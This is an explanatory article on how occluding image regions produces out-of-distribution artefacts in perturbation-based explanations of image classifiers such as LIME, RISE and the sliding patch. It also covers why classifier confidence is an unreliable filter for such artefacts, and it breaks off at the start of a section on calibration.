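# Out-of-distribution artefacts from occluding image regions, and whether classifier confidence can filter them out

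## How hiding parts of an image is used to explain a classifier

Perturbation-based explanation methods try to identify which parts of an image led a classifier to its prediction. They hide parts of the image, run the classifier on each partly hidden copy and record how the output changes. Covert, Lundberg and Lee (2020), in *Explaining by Removing*, counted 26 methods that remove parts of an input, not all of them for images. *Inpainting Insights* (Lindl, Chaves and Garreau, 2026) still describes three of these, LIME, SHAP and RISE, as foundational tools for interpreting image classifiers. However, a partly hidden photograph is an unusual input, so the classifier's output may partly reflect the hiding itself. Researchers have tried to filter out the affected outputs, often using the classifier's own confidence.

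### The classifier and its confidence

An image classifier is a function that takes the pixel values of an image and returns one number for each class in a fixed list. The network that Zeiler and Fergus (2013) studied in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks* had 1,000 classes and learned from 1.3 million labelled photographs in the ImageNet collection. Its last layers compute a raw score for each class, called a logit, which can be any real number. The softmax function then turns the logits z₁, …, z_C into class probabilities:

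p_c = exp(z_c) / Σₖ exp(zₖ)

Logits of 4, 2 and 1, for example, give probabilities of about 0.84, 0.11 and 0.04. Only the differences between logits matter, since adding the same amount to all of them leaves every probability unchanged. The probabilities always sum to one, so a classifier without a "none of these" class divides all of its probability among the listed classes, even when the input is a blank grey rectangle.

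A classifier's confidence is the largest probability it assigns to any class. The target class is the one whose prediction someone wants explained, and its probability differs from the confidence whenever it is not the top class. In *Why Should I Trust You?*, Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) ran Google's Inception network on a picture of a dog with an acoustic guitar and obtained 0.32 for "electric guitar", 0.24 for "acoustic guitar" and 0.21 for "Labrador". If "Labrador" is the target class, its probability is 0.21, while the confidence is 0.32.

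Training adjusts the network's parameters so that the correct class gets a high probability on the training images. The training distribution describes what kinds of images the source of those images produces and how often, in this case mostly photographs of whole scenes with objects in their usual surroundings. *Resisting Out-of-Distribution Data Problem in Perturbation of XAI* (Qiu, Yang and colleagues, 2021) calls data that follow this distribution in-distribution and data inconsistent with it out-of-distribution. A new photograph of a dog is in-distribution for the ImageNet network even though the training set never contained it, while a chest X-ray is out-of-distribution. Training did not constrain the output for X-rays, so the network returns whatever its fitted function happens to give.

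### Why hiding a region seems a natural test

High accuracy does not show what a classifier relies on. Zeiler and Fergus covered parts of photographs to find out whether their network located the object or merely used the surroundings. Covert and colleagues trace this reasoning to John Stuart Mill's method of difference, which holds that if two cases differ in only one circumstance, and the effect occurs only where that circumstance is present, the circumstance is the cause or part of it. Anyone who can submit images and read the output probabilities can run this test, without access to the inside of the network.

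Hiding parts of an image can expose faults in a classifier. Ribeiro and colleagues deliberately trained a bad classifier to tell wolves from huskies, using 20 pictures in which every wolf stood in snow and no husky did. On 60 further pictures, it predicted "wolf" wherever there was snow or a light background at the bottom. The researchers showed ten of its predictions to 27 graduate students who had taken a machine-learning course. Before seeing explanations, 10 of the 27 trusted the classifier and 12 mentioned snow as a possible feature. After seeing which regions the explanations picked out, 3 trusted it and 25 mentioned snow.

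A classifier needs a value for every pixel, so hiding a region means replacing its pixels with something else, such as black, grey, the region's average colour or a blurred version of the original. These replacement values are called the fill, and the resulting picture is called a masked image.

An invented example with two regions, A and B, makes the procedures easier to compare. Suppose the classifier gives the target class these probabilities:

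| Visible regions | Target-class probability |
|---|---|
| A and B | 0.9 |
| A only | 0.8 |
| B only | 0.3 |
| Neither | 0.1 |

Revealing region A raises the target-class probability by 0.6 when B is visible (0.9 − 0.3) and by 0.7 when B is hidden (0.8 − 0.1), an average of 0.65. Revealing B raises it by 0.1 when A is visible (0.9 − 0.8) and by 0.2 when A is hidden (0.3 − 0.1), an average of 0.15. Below, u(S) is the target-class probability when the regions in the set S are visible and a fill covers the rest, and D is the set of all regions.

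### The sliding patch

Zeiler and Fergus moved a grey square across the image and recorded the output at each position. The importance of the covered region i is the fall in target-class probability:

aᵢ = u(D) − u(D without i)

In their example of a Pomeranian with a ball, covering the dog's face with the square sharply lowered the probability of "pomeranian" and, with the ball still visible, made "tennis ball" the top class. Repeating the measurement across the image gives a heat map, whose appearance depends on the size of the square. The appendix to *Grad-CAM* (2016), a paper on a different explanation method, compares squares from 10×10 to 90×90 pixels and chooses 35×35 as a good compromise between sharpness and smoothness.

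In the two-region example, the patch gives A an importance of 0.6 and B an importance of 0.1. Both are a little below the average effects because the patch measures a region's contribution only while everything else is visible. The scores can be badly misleading when regions duplicate each other. If a photograph shows two dogs, covering either one may barely change the probability of "dog", so both get a score near zero even though the prediction depends on them jointly.

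### LIME

LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations), the method of Ribeiro and colleagues, hides many regions at once, in random combinations. Garreau and Mardaoui (2021), in *What Does LIME Really See in Images?*, set out the default procedure of its image version:

1. A segmentation algorithm divides the image into superpixels, patches of similar colour, often around a hundred of them.
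2. For each of 1,000 masked images, a fair coin toss decides whether each superpixel j stays visible (zⱼ = 1) or gets its own mean colour as a fill (zⱼ = 0).
3. The classifier returns the target-class probability yᵢ for each masked image i.
4. Each masked image gets a weight πᵢ that falls as more of it is hidden.
5. A linear model predicts the probabilities from the on/off variables. Its coefficients β are the attributions, and they minimise

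Σᵢ πᵢ (yᵢ − β₀ − Σⱼ βⱼ zᵢⱼ)² + λ Σⱼ βⱼ²

The last term, a ridge penalty, discourages large coefficients and has little effect with 1,000 samples. The user usually sees the five superpixels with the largest positive coefficients.

The weights are meant to keep the explanation local, so that it describes the classifier's behaviour near the original image. With the default settings, an untouched image would have weight 1, an image with half its superpixels hidden has weight 0.50, and a completely masked one has 0.0003. But LIME chooses whether to hide each superpixel by a coin toss, so with a hundred superpixels it nearly always hides between 40 and 60. It therefore fits its explanation almost entirely to images with about half their superpixels filled in, and rarely samples the lightly masked images that the weighting favours.

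Garreau and Mardaoui also worked out what the coefficients converge to. When the weights are nearly equal, βⱼ is the mean probability over masked images that show superpixel j, minus the mean over those that hide it. For the two-region example, that is 0.85 − 0.20 = 0.65 for A and 0.60 − 0.45 = 0.15 for B, the same as the average effects. Their formula also implies that the coefficient can be near zero even for a superpixel that matters if the fill closely resembles the original content, because hiding the superpixel then changes little.

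The SHAP methods are based on the Shapley value, a rule from cooperative game theory that averages a region's effect over every order in which the regions could become visible. With two regions, it again gives 0.65 and 0.15. The values always add up to the difference in the classifier's output between the unmasked and the fully masked image, which is 0.8 here.

### RISE

Petsiuk, Das and Saenko (2018), in *RISE* (Randomized Input Sampling for Explanation), dispensed with both the superpixels and the linear fit. Their procedure draws a coarse grid of random zeros and ones, enlarges it smoothly to slightly more than the size of the image and crops it at a random offset. It then multiplies the image by the result, so that pixels under a zero turn black and pixels near a boundary are partly dimmed. After N such masks M₁, …, M_N, the importance of a pixel λ in image x is

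S(λ) ≈ Σᵢ f(x ⊙ Mᵢ) Mᵢ(λ) / (N · E[M])

where f is the target-class probability, ⊙ means pixel-by-pixel multiplication and E[M] is the average visibility of a pixel. In words, the map is an average of the masks, each weighted by the probability that the classifier gave to the target class under it. A pixel scores highly if the probability tends to be high when that pixel is visible.

In one example, a standard network shown a photograph of several sheep also predicted "cow". The saliency map for "cow" highlighted the one black sheep.

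In the two-region example, with all four masked images equally likely, RISE gives A a score of (0.9 + 0.8)/2 = 0.85 and B a score of (0.9 + 0.3)/2 = 0.60. This ranking agrees with LIME's, but the scores don't measure each region's effect because RISE never subtracts the average probability for images in which the region is hidden. A region with no influence would still score 0.525, the mean of the four probabilities, so RISE's maps are for comparing pixels within one image.

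Petsiuk and colleagues made their masks by smoothly enlarging coarse grids, partly to avoid sharp edges. They also wanted to avoid switching pixels on and off independently, which may cause what they call adversarial effects, where slight changes in pixel values greatly change the output.

### Searching for a small set that keeps the prediction

The fourth procedure produces a set of regions where the others produce scores. It looks for the smallest set that, shown alone, still yields the prediction:

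minimise |S| subject to u(S) ≥ t

Here |S| is the number of regions in S, and t is a threshold. Some authors require 90% of the original probability, while others require only that the label stay the same. With t = 0.5, the answer in the two-region example is A alone, since A reaches 0.8 and B only 0.3.

An image with 50 superpixels, the number used for LIME in *Explaining image classifiers by removing input features using generative models* (2019), has about 10¹⁵ possible sets of them, too many to check. Carter, Mueller and colleagues (2018), in *What made you do this?*, used backward selection, which starts from the full input and repeatedly hides the part whose removal lowers the probability least. Fong and Vedaldi (2017), in *Interpretable Explanations of Black Boxes by Meaningful Perturbation*, let the mask take values between 0 and 1 and improved it step by step with the network's gradients.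 They also ran the opposite search, for the smallest region whose removal makes the probability drop sharply. *Generating Part-Based Global Explanations Via Correspondence* (2025) uses beam search, which keeps several promising sets at each step, to collect as many minimal sets as possible, because one image often has more than one. For example, either a dog's head or its body may be enough on its own.

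A set of pixels can be sufficient for a classification without being necessary for it. *Sufficient, Necessary and Complete Causal Explanations in Image Classification* (2025) therefore adds a test that masks the candidate set and leaves the rest of the image unchanged. Minimal sufficient sets are currently used on medical images, as in *Generating Medical Image Counterfactuals using Causal Explanations* (2026).

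### The assumption behind all four

Each procedure treats u(S) as the classifier's output for the same scene minus some information. Covert and colleagues give this idea an exact form. Ideally, u(S) would be the average output over all the images that agree with the visible part, with every possible content of the hidden part counted in proportion to how plausible it is there:

u(S) = E[ f(X) | X_S = x_S ]

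where X is an image drawn from the data distribution and x_S is the visible part of the image in question. On that reading, the 0.3 for "B only" would be the average target-class probability for images that contain B, with the content of A unknown. What the procedures actually compute is f for one composite picture, B next to a patch of grey. The two numbers agree only if the grey patch works as a neutral stand-in for not knowing. Qiu and colleagues put the point in terms of distributions: without a correction, the methods implicitly assume that all masked images belong to the distribution of the original dataset.

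The formulas can't detect when this is false. Fong and Vedaldi report that hiding a box over the back bumper in a picture of a truck raised the probability of "truck" from 0.717 to 0.850. The bumper may have counted as evidence for another class, or the altered patch may have looked to the network like part of a truck. Either way, the probability rises by 0.133 and the attribution is the same. This is a greater concern for the searches, because they try a great many masked images and keep those with a high probability, whatever produced it. *Explain Yourself, Briefly! Self-Explaining Neural Networks with Concise Sufficient Reasons* (Bassan, Eliav and Gur, 2025) names heavy reliance on out-of-distribution inputs as one of the two main limitations of such methods.

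If the grey patch over A itself raises or lowers the target class's probability, the 0.3 in the example is wrong as a measure of lost information, and so the 0.65 for A is wrong too. The classifier's confidence on each masked image is a possible warning sign, available without extra computation. But it is far from clear that this confidence can be trusted on such images. Qiu and colleagues cite a handwritten-digit classifier that was 91% confident about random noise. What happens to an explanation when masking does more than remove information from the scene, and can the classifier's confidence reveal when this happens?

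## How a mask changes what the classifier responds to

Covering a dog's face with a grey square removes the face from the image and adds a square, and the classifier's output depends on both changes. In *Towards Improved Input Masking for Convolutional Neural Networks*, Balasubramanian and Feizi (2022) write that masking an image removes the original content, replaces it with a new colour, and introduces the shape of the mask. A masking artefact is any part of the change in output that comes from the mask's colour, edges or shape.

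### What a mask adds to the picture

No fill colour is neutral for every class. Dabkowski and Gal (2017), in *Real Time Image Saliency for Black Box Classifiers*, point out that painting a region green may supply evidence for grass and so raise the probability of classes that often appear with it, such as "giraffe". Black and grey have the same problem. Balasubramanian and Feizi blacked out the main object in ImageNet photographs and ran ResNet-50, a widely used convolutional network, on the results. The network often labelled masked prairie grouse as "black grouse", and masked bee-eaters as "kite" or "vulture". For other classes, the fill helps the classifier reach the right answer because it resembles the object it replaced. Sunglasses are often black, and obelisks are usually grey.

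A mask also creates edges. The layers of a convolutional network slide small filters across the image, and each filter computes a weighted sum of the values in a window. For example, a filter with the weights −1 and +1 subtracts each pixel from its right-hand neighbour. On an even surface of brightness 0.6 it gives 0. Where a black patch begins it gives −0.6, and where the photograph resumes it gives +0.6, as it would at the outline of a real object. When Balasubramanian and Feizi set a central square to zero at every layer of ResNet-50, they found a bright line of activity along the square's top edge, and they suspect that the abrupt jump in values triggers edge-sensitive filters. Discarding the outputs of windows that contain both visible pixels and fill would not solve the problem, because each layer would lose another strip of the visible image until nothing remained.

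The length of a mask's edges depends on how the hidden area is arranged. One 64×64 square has a perimeter of 256 pixels. Sixteen separate 16×16 squares hide the same area with a combined perimeter of 1,024 pixels.

The outline of a mask can reveal what it hides. A black region in the shape of a pair of sunglasses still looks like sunglasses. To test this, Balasubramanian and Feizi first masked the object along its outline and measured ResNet-50's accuracy. They then cut the mask into four quarters and moved each to the opposite corner, which keeps the masked area the same but destroys the outline. Moving the quarters also uncovers parts of the object, so accuracy should rise. If it rises only a little, the outline was probably contributing to the original accuracy. With black and grey fills, accuracy for sunglasses and obelisks rose much less than it did with layer masking, a technique that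 keeps the fill out of the network's computations. For some classes, such as T-shirts, ResNet-50 was more accurate when the object was fully hidden behind its own silhouette than after the quarters were moved. Someone who saw only the accuracy with the silhouette intact might conclude that the network recognises T-shirts from their surroundings.

The layout of many small masks also matters. Balasubramanian and Feizi removed more and more of each image in different orders and averaged ResNet-50's accuracy across all the removal steps. "Salient" here describes regions that an existing set of saliency maps marks as important for the class.

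| Order of removal | 16×16 squares, black | Superpixels, black | 16×16 squares, layer masking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.181 | 0.347 | 0.577 |
| Most salient first | 0.340 | 0.200 | 0.484 |
| Least salient first | 0.582 | 0.657 | 0.703 |

Blacking out squares at random did more damage than blacking out the most salient squares first, although it spared more of the important content. Balasubramanian and Feizi attribute this to scattered black squares looking like a maze or a crossword, whereas the most salient squares tend to lie together in one block. With superpixels and with layer masking, removing the most salient regions first did the most damage, as would be expected if only the missing content mattered.

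Finally, a fill removes context, the surroundings that help to identify what remains visible. This is a real loss of information, but its size depends on the fill. *What Pixels Are Enough?* (2026) kept the same pixels visible in ten images and filled the rest with either grey or a heavily blurred copy of the original. It compared a vision transformer's internal summary of each masked image with its summary of the untouched photograph. The average similarity, where 1 means the two summaries point in the same direction, was 0.740 with grey and 0.918 with blur. The blurred copy preserves the broad layout of light and colour, so some of the gain is context that grey would have removed. The comparison also favours blur because the procedure that chose the visible pixels had used a blurred fill.

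### Masks that defeat the classifier without hiding anything

Researchers first met severe masking artefacts when they let an algorithm search for the most effective mask. Dabkowski and Gal write the masked image as

E = X ⊙ M + A ⊙ (1 − M)

where X is the original image, A is the fill and M is a mask with values between 0 (hidden) and 1 (visible). Suppose that A is black and that M is 0.98 at some pixels and 1 at the others. The mask then darkens some pixels by 2% and hides nothing that a person would notice. But a search that adjusts every value of M to lower the target-class probability can find the particular pattern of darkening that disturbs the network most. Dabkowski and Gal show a photograph that a classifier confidently recognised as a "tabby cat" until they applied a nearly invisible mask of this kind.

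Fong and Vedaldi had the same problem when they searched for the smallest region whose removal destroys a prediction. In one photograph, the mask formed elaborate swirls along the rim of a cup. In another, it left a pole intact and put sharp marks in the sky beside it. These masks show that the network is sensitive to such patterns, but Fong and Vedaldi wanted to know how it behaves on ordinary images, which almost never look like these masked ones. They found constant colours and noise more prone to the problem than blur, because sharp colour contrasts make artefacts easier to create.

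Their remedies make it hard for a mask to depend on fine detail. During the search they shifted the mask at random by a few pixels, so that a pattern that worked in only one exact position would fail. They also computed the mask on a coarse 28×28 grid before enlarging it, and penalised differences between neighbouring mask values. Dabkowski and Gal used a similar penalty and varied the fill at random during training, using a blurred copy of the image half the time and a random colour with noise otherwise. They warn that artefacts may still occur, and that blur removes little from scenes such as a seashore or mountains, which contain little fine detail.

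LIME and RISE choose their masks at random and never search for harmful patterns, but the most thorough study of random masks found that they can still cause out-of-distribution artefacts.

### Blacking out patches and dropping tokens

In *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging*, Jain, Salman and colleagues (2022) removed increasing numbers of patches from 10,000 ImageNet photographs. A 224×224 image contains 196 patches of 16×16 pixels. For a ResNet-50, they painted the removed patches black. For comparison, they used ViT-S, a vision transformer of similar size, which let them remove patches without filling them in.

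A vision transformer cuts an image into patches and turns each into a token, a list of numbers that represents the patch's content and position. Its attention layers then update each token with a weighted average of information from all the tokens:

outputᵢ = Σⱼ aᵢⱼ vⱼ

Here vⱼ is the information from token j, and the weights aᵢⱼ sum to one over all tokens present. The formula works for any number of tokens, so Jain and colleagues could hide a patch by deleting its token after the network had added the position information. The sum loses one term, the remaining weights again add up to one, and every other token keeps its original position. A convolutional network has no equivalent operation because its filters need a value at every point of the grid.

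They removed patches in random order, most salient first and least salient first, using a ResNet-50's own saliency map as a rough guide to importance for both networks. The two behaved very differently:

- With a random half of the patches gone, ResNet-50's predictions piled up in a few unrelated classes, such as "maze", "crossword puzzle" and "carton". ViT-S still spread its predictions roughly evenly over the classes.
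- ResNet-50 quickly changed its predictions even when the least salient patches went first. ViT-S kept its original prediction on most images with large parts missing.
- By the time a quarter of the image was gone, ResNet-50's new predictions had largely lost any relation to the original ones, as measured by distance in WordNet, a dictionary that arranges concepts in a hierarchy. When ViT-S changed its prediction, it usually moved to a related class.

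In one example, ResNet-50 classified a photograph of a flatworm as a crossword, a jigsaw puzzle or a cliff dwelling, depending on which patches were black. ViT-S classified it as a flatworm or a sea slug.

Jain and colleagues found similar bias whether they filled the masked regions with the average colour of the dataset, a random colour for each image or a random colour for each pixel. Blurring reduced the bias, but they could still roughly tell what was in a fully blurred image, so blurring only partly hides a region. Very large patches also reduced the bias, which fits the idea that edges and layout contribute to it. The bias persisted with superpixels and in three other convolutional networks (a smaller ResNet, InceptionV3 and VGG-16).

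However, the main comparison changes both the architecture and the masking method, since ResNet-50 received black patches while ViT-S had the masked tokens dropped. An appendix also tests ViT-S with black patches. It showed much less bias than ResNet-50 on all three measures, and dropping tokens reduced the bias further. So a good part of the advantage comes from the transformer itself, and avoiding a fill adds to it. Differences in data augmentation are unlikely to explain this, since Jain and colleagues trained both networks with the same basic random crops and flips. They might explain it in other studies, because common training recipes grey out random parts of images, and networks trained that way perform much better with grey fills.

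### Unstable explanations and an uninformative test

To test how this affects explanations, Jain and colleagues ran LIME with eight fill colours, made by setting red, green and blue each to zero or full strength. For each of the 28 pairs of colours, they measured how much the two lists of most important patches overlapped. The ResNet-50 lists overlapped barely more than random lists would, so LIME's explanation of this network depended heavily on an arbitrary choice of colour. The ViT-S lists agreed perfectly, but only because dropping a token involves no colour, so their agreement is not evidence that they are correct.

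The top-k test, a common way to check an explanation, removes the k patches that the explanation ranks highest and counts how many predictions change. Removing the patches picked by a good explanation should change more predictions than removing those picked by a poor one. Jain and colleagues compared four explanations for each network: its own LIME explanation, one from an identical network trained from a different random start, one from the other architecture, and a random ranking. On ResNet-50, all four changed predictions at about the same rate. On ViT-S, the network's own explanation worked best, the one from the identical network came second, and the other two had little effect.

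The ResNet-50 result shows that this test cannot separate good explanations from bad ones on this network. The test uses black patches, and if these change most predictions wherever they lie, even a perfect explanation cannot beat a random one. The result therefore leaves open how good LIME's explanations were. The researchers got the same result when they replaced LIME with Fong and Vedaldi's learned masks.

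They then tried to bring masked images into the training distribution by training new networks on images with a random half of the patches removed, following an approach called ROAR (RemOve And Retrain). The retrained ResNet-50 changed its predictions far less often under masking, and its own explanation did better than the other three in the top-k test. The retrained ViT-S behaved much like the original, which is good evidence that dropping tokens was already fairly harmless on ImageNet, even though the original network had always received all 196 tokens in training.

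Retraining is slow (a ResNet-50 took about 20 hours on four graphics processors), and it produces a different network. An explanation of the new network may be false of the original, which is the one people wanted to understand. Retraining also doesn't remove every artefact. Balasubramanian and Feizi tested a ResNet-50 trained on images with grey patches. It handled grey areas well, but it still seemed to use the outline of the mask for classes such as sunglasses and megaliths.

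### A measure of missingness bias

Jain and colleagues called the systematic pull towards certain classes missingness bias. Sridhar, Xue and Wong (2026), in *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations*, measure it by comparing how often the classifier predicts each class with and without masks. Let p_c be the share of unmasked images that it assigns to class c, and q_c the share of masked images. The bias is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the two sets of shares:

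bias = Σ_c q_c ln(q_c / p_c)

It is zero when masking leaves every share unchanged, and grows as the shares move apart. Take an invented set of 100 brain scans that a classifier splits evenly between "tumour" and "healthy":

| | "Tumour" | "Healthy" | Predictions changed | Bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No mask | 50 | 50 | | |
| Mask 1 | 20 | 80 | 30 | 0.19 |
| Mask 2 | 50 | 50 | 40 | 0 |

Mask 1 turns 30 "tumour" predictions into "healthy", so the measured bias is 0.2 ln(0.2/0.5) + 0.8 ln(0.8/0.5) ≈ 0.19. Mask 2 turns 20 "tumour" predictions into "healthy" and 20 "healthy" ones into "tumour". It changes more predictions than Mask 1, but the changes cancel out and the measured bias is zero. The measure also depends only on the top class. If a mask lowers the probability of "tumour" from 0.95 to 0.55 on every scan, the measured bias is still zero, although LIME's coefficients could change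 a lot.

When the classifier spreads its predictions on unmasked images evenly over C classes, the formula reduces to ln C minus the entropy of its predictions on masked images. Entropy is high when predictions are spread out and low when they are concentrated. Jain and colleagues plotted this entropy, and its fall in ResNet-50 reflects the concentration of predictions in "maze" and "crossword puzzle".

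A positive value doesn't prove that there is an artefact either, because covering tumours ought to produce more "healthy" predictions. Sridhar and colleagues therefore looked at scans in which the tumour remained visible. In one, a ViT-B/16 transformer correctly predicted "tumour" from the whole scan and from a version showing only some of the relevant regions. When the researchers blacked out irrelevant regions and left the tumour in view, the model predicted "healthy". The shift towards "healthy" persisted across the dataset when they avoided masking the central patches, where tumours are most likely to be.

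Their results also show that removing patches without a fill doesn't always reduce the bias much. On one of their three medical image collections, the bias was 0.170 with black patches and 0.150 when a modified transformer ignored the hidden patches. Kang, Anzaku and colleagues (2025), in *Token-Based Detection of Spurious Correlations in Vision Transformers*, argue that dropping tokens keeps the input within the range that a transformer naturally handles. That seems true of ViT-S on ImageNet, but the medical result suggests that it doesn't hold for every transformer and dataset. Sridhar and colleagues got much lower bias by correcting the classifier's outputs afterwards.

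### Why one masked image rarely settles the matter

Hiding evidence should change predictions. If someone covers the only dog in a photograph, a classifier that still predicts "dog" with full confidence has a problem. The difficulty is to say how much of a change is legitimate. Let f(x) be the target-class probability for the original image and f(x′) the probability for the masked one. Let u* be the ideal value from the previous section, the average probability over all plausible contents of the hidden region. Then

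f(x) − f(x′) = [f(x) − u*] + [u* − f(x′)]

The first bracket is the effect of lost evidence and the second is the masking artefact. In the two-region example, hiding region A lowered the probability from 0.9 to 0.3. If u* is 0.3, the whole fall of 0.6 comes from lost evidence. If u* is 0.6, half of it is artefact. If u* is 0.1, lost evidence lowered the probability by 0.8, but the artefact raised it by 0.2 and so hid part of that effect. One masked image gives only the total fall, which is the same in all three cases.

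The new prediction is sometimes a clue to whether the mask caused the error. Kang and colleagues show masked photographs in which ResNet-50 classified a brambling (a small bird) as a "crossword puzzle" and a panda as a "soccer ball". The mask almost certainly caused the first error. The second is harder to judge because the panda's visible black and white fur could have led to it. Vision transformers classified both photographs correctly with the hidden tokens dropped, so the visible parts held enough evidence for those networks, though ResNet-50 may have needed more.

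*A Meaningful Perturbation Metric for Evaluating Explainability Methods* (2025) criticises existing tests for counting a switch to any other class as a success. An explanation therefore gets as much credit when the classifier switches to "crossword puzzle" as when the mask removes real evidence for the original class.

Another option is to repeat the measurement with a different fill. If the result changes, it reflected more than the lost evidence. *Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection* (2026) did this for three networks that classify defects. Its test removes the pixels ranked most important first and records how fast the prediction collapses, with lower scores being better.

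| Network | Black fill | Blurred fill |
|---|---|---|
| ViT-Tiny | 0.221 | 0.693 |
| Swin-Tiny | 0.440 | 0.700 |
| ResNet18 with attention modules | 0.486 | 0.559 |

The ResNet ranked last with a black fill and first with a mild blur. We can't tell from this comparison which ranking is right, because the black fill may add false signals and the blur may leave much of the defect visible.

Despite such results, researchers still use black fills to produce the reference values for judging explanation methods. In *Hide and Seek*, Tokas, Nair and colleagues (2026) measured how much a visual concept such as a smile matters to a ResNet-18, a ViT-B/16 and a ConvNeXt by blacking out the relevant region and recording the change in probability. They then scored several explanation methods by how well they agreed with these values. If the black region itself affected the output, the reference values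 contain that error, and a method with the same error gets a better score because of it. Their own method also hides regions, though it uses whichever of seven fills seems to hide the concept best. They acknowledge that this similarity could inflate its score, and they ran an additional experiment to address the concern.

A better control is to mask an irrelevant region and see how much the output changes. *Peek-a-Boo Reasoning* (Chaturvedi, Nair and colleagues, 2025) applied this control to vision-language models, which answer questions about images in words. In one picture, a boy on a sofa looks at a panda with a laptop. After the researchers covered the panda with a black rectangle, the model inferred that the boy was watching television. Across 1,611 examples, masking the relevant region changed 75% of GPT-4o's answers, and masking an irrelevant one changed 58%. For Gemini 1.5 Flash,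 the figures were 59% and 27%.

The gap between the two conditions, 17 percentage points for GPT-4o and 32 for Gemini, is more informative than either condition's figure alone. The study counted an answer as changed when an automatic measure of its similarity to the original fell below 0.90, which rewording alone could cause, and the prompt for masked images was worded slightly differently. Most of GPT-4o's changes appear to have had little to do with the hidden evidence, but these two factors could account for some of them. Both models are also well behind current ones.

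An unchanged answer can also mislead, because the model may not be relying on the visual evidence that was altered. In *Diagnosing Visual Ignorance in Vision-Language Models*, Zhou, Zhang and Wang (2026) blurred images in steps until no outlines remained. On one benchmark, RePOPE, about half of the answers never changed, and more than 90% of those were correct. The models were apparently answering from expectation or from very coarse cues. In a separate experiment, they edited pictures to change the correct count, for example by giving an ostrich a third leg. A small Qwen model answered correctly for 138 of the original pictures, and in 131 of those cases it gave the same answer for the edited version.

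## What confidence means on a masked image, and how it can be recalibrated

A classifier's confidence measures how probable it rates one of the listed classes relative to the others, not how closely the image resembles the training data. Using low confidence to detect out-of-distribution masked images assumes that such images receive low confidence, but nothing in how a classifier computes its probabilities ensures this.

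### Relative evidence and familiarity

The usual training objective makes the softmax output an estimate of P(y | x), the probability of class y given image x. By Bayes' rule,

P(y | x) = P(x | y) P(y) / Σₖ P(x | k) P(k)

where P(x | y) describes how common image x is among images of class y. Suppose that dogs and cats are equally common, and that a certain photograph turns up nine times as often among dog pictures as among cat pictures. The formula gives "dog" a probability of 0.9. If another picture is a million times rarer in both groups but has the same nine-to-one ratio, the factor of a million cancels and "dog" again gets 0.9. So even a classifier that estimated these probabilities perfectly could be as confident about a bizarre picture as about an ordinary one.

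With a real classifier, the ratio itself may also be wrong for a bizarre image, because training fits the classifier's output only for images like those in the training set.

Low confidence is not a reliable sign of unfamiliarity either. The picture of a dog with a guitar that Ribeiro and colleagues used got a top probability of only 0.32, because it showed objects from several of the classifier's classes, which had to share the probability.

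### Why ReLU networks can be confident far from their training data

Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, proved that a large family of networks becomes more and more confident as the input moves away from the data in almost any direction. These networks use the rectified linear unit (ReLU), which replaces negative values with zero and leaves positive values unchanged. The family includes convolutional networks with residual connections and with max or average pooling. The proof runs as follows:

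1. A ReLU network divides the space of possible inputs into a finite number of regions with flat sides. Within each region, the logits are a linear function of the input plus a constant, f(x) = Vx + a.
2. Take an input x and multiply all its values by a growing number α. Because there are finitely many regions and each is convex, αx eventually enters one region and stays there.
3. In that region, the gap between the logits of classes i and j is α(vᵢ − vⱼ)·x + (aᵢ − aⱼ), where vᵢ is the row of V for class i. The gap grows in proportion to α unless (vᵢ − vⱼ)·x happens to be zero.
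4. Softmax depends only on these gaps, so the probability of the leading class tends to 1.

The theorem requires that no region's matrix V has two identical rows. Identical rows would mean that two classes respond to every pixel in the same way. Hein and colleagues consider this condition very weak, since a normally trained network would hardly ever violate it. The result then holds for every x except a set of zero volume.

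In a hypothetical two-class case where the gap between the logits is 2α + 1, the confidence is 0.95 at α = 1, 0.993 at α = 2 and 0.99998 at α = 5. Dividing the logits by 2 is a simple way to make a network less confident. It lowers these values to 0.82, 0.92 and 0.996, but they still approach 1 as α grows. Hein and colleagues conclude that neither this kind of rescaling nor an option to reject uncertain inputs will catch these cases.

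Other kinds of classifier behave differently. A radial basis function network computes each logit as a weighted sum with one term per training image, and each term shrinks as the input gets farther from that image. When the input is far from every training image, all the logits are close to zero, so each of the K classes gets a probability of about 1/K.

However, the theorem doesn't directly apply to masked images. Hein and colleagues point out that α cannot grow without limit, because pixel values lie between 0 and 1. A black fill sets pixels to zero, whereas the theorem is about making them larger. The theorem also doesn't cover vision transformers, because attention multiplies parts of the input together and is not linear within regions. So we can't use it to predict how confident a network will be about a half-black photograph. It does show that standard training doesn't inherently make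 a network less confident as inputs become stranger.

Hein and colleagues tried to add such a tendency by training networks to give equal probabilities to all classes on noise images. Simply adding noise images to the training data was not enough, because the networks remained highly confident about other images close to the noise. In a stronger version, they searched near each noise image for the image that the network classified most confidently, and trained on that. This significantly reduced confidence on noise and on photographs from unrelated collections but, like retraining on masked images, it produces a new network.

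### Confidence and artefacts in four cases

A mask may hide the evidence for the target class or leave it visible, and its colour, edges and shape may affect the output a little or a lot. The classifier's confidence can be high or low in any of these four combinations.

| Evidence | Artefact | How confidence can be high | How confidence can be low |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kept | Weak | The object is in plain view | The original photograph was already ambiguous |
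| Kept | Strong | The mask outweighs the object, or its colour happens to support the right class | The object and the mask favour different classes |
| Lost | Weak | The rest of the image supports another class | Little in the rest of the image favours any class |
| Lost | Strong | The mask looks like a crossword, or its outline gives the object away | The mask slightly resembles several classes |

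If a mask covers the only tumour in a scan, a classifier that gives "healthy" a probability of 0.95 may be producing a reasonable output for the visible part of the image. The same probability is an artefact if the tumour is still visible and black patches elsewhere caused the prediction.

Low confidence is just as ambiguous. A probability of 0.1 for "dog" is the measurement the explanation method needs if the mask covers the dog and leaves only a plain wall, but it is an error if the dog is in full view between black squares.

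An unrelated prediction such as "maze" can indicate an artefact, as in the experiments of Jain and colleagues, but a classifier whose only classes are "tumour" and "healthy" cannot make an unrelated prediction.

### Calibration

Confidence can still be meaningful in another way: it can match how often the classifier is right. Decker, Tresp and Buettner (2025), in *Improving Perturbation-based Explanations by Understanding the Role of Uncertainty Calibration*, studied whether it does so on masked images. A calibrated classifier satisfies

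P(Y = k | f(X)ₖ = p) = p

for every class k and every probability p, where Y is the true label and f(X)ₖ is the probability that the classifier gives to class k. Among all the images to which a calibrated classifier gives "dog" a probability of 0.8, 80% are labelled "dog". A masked image keeps the label of the original photograph, even if the mask covers the object.

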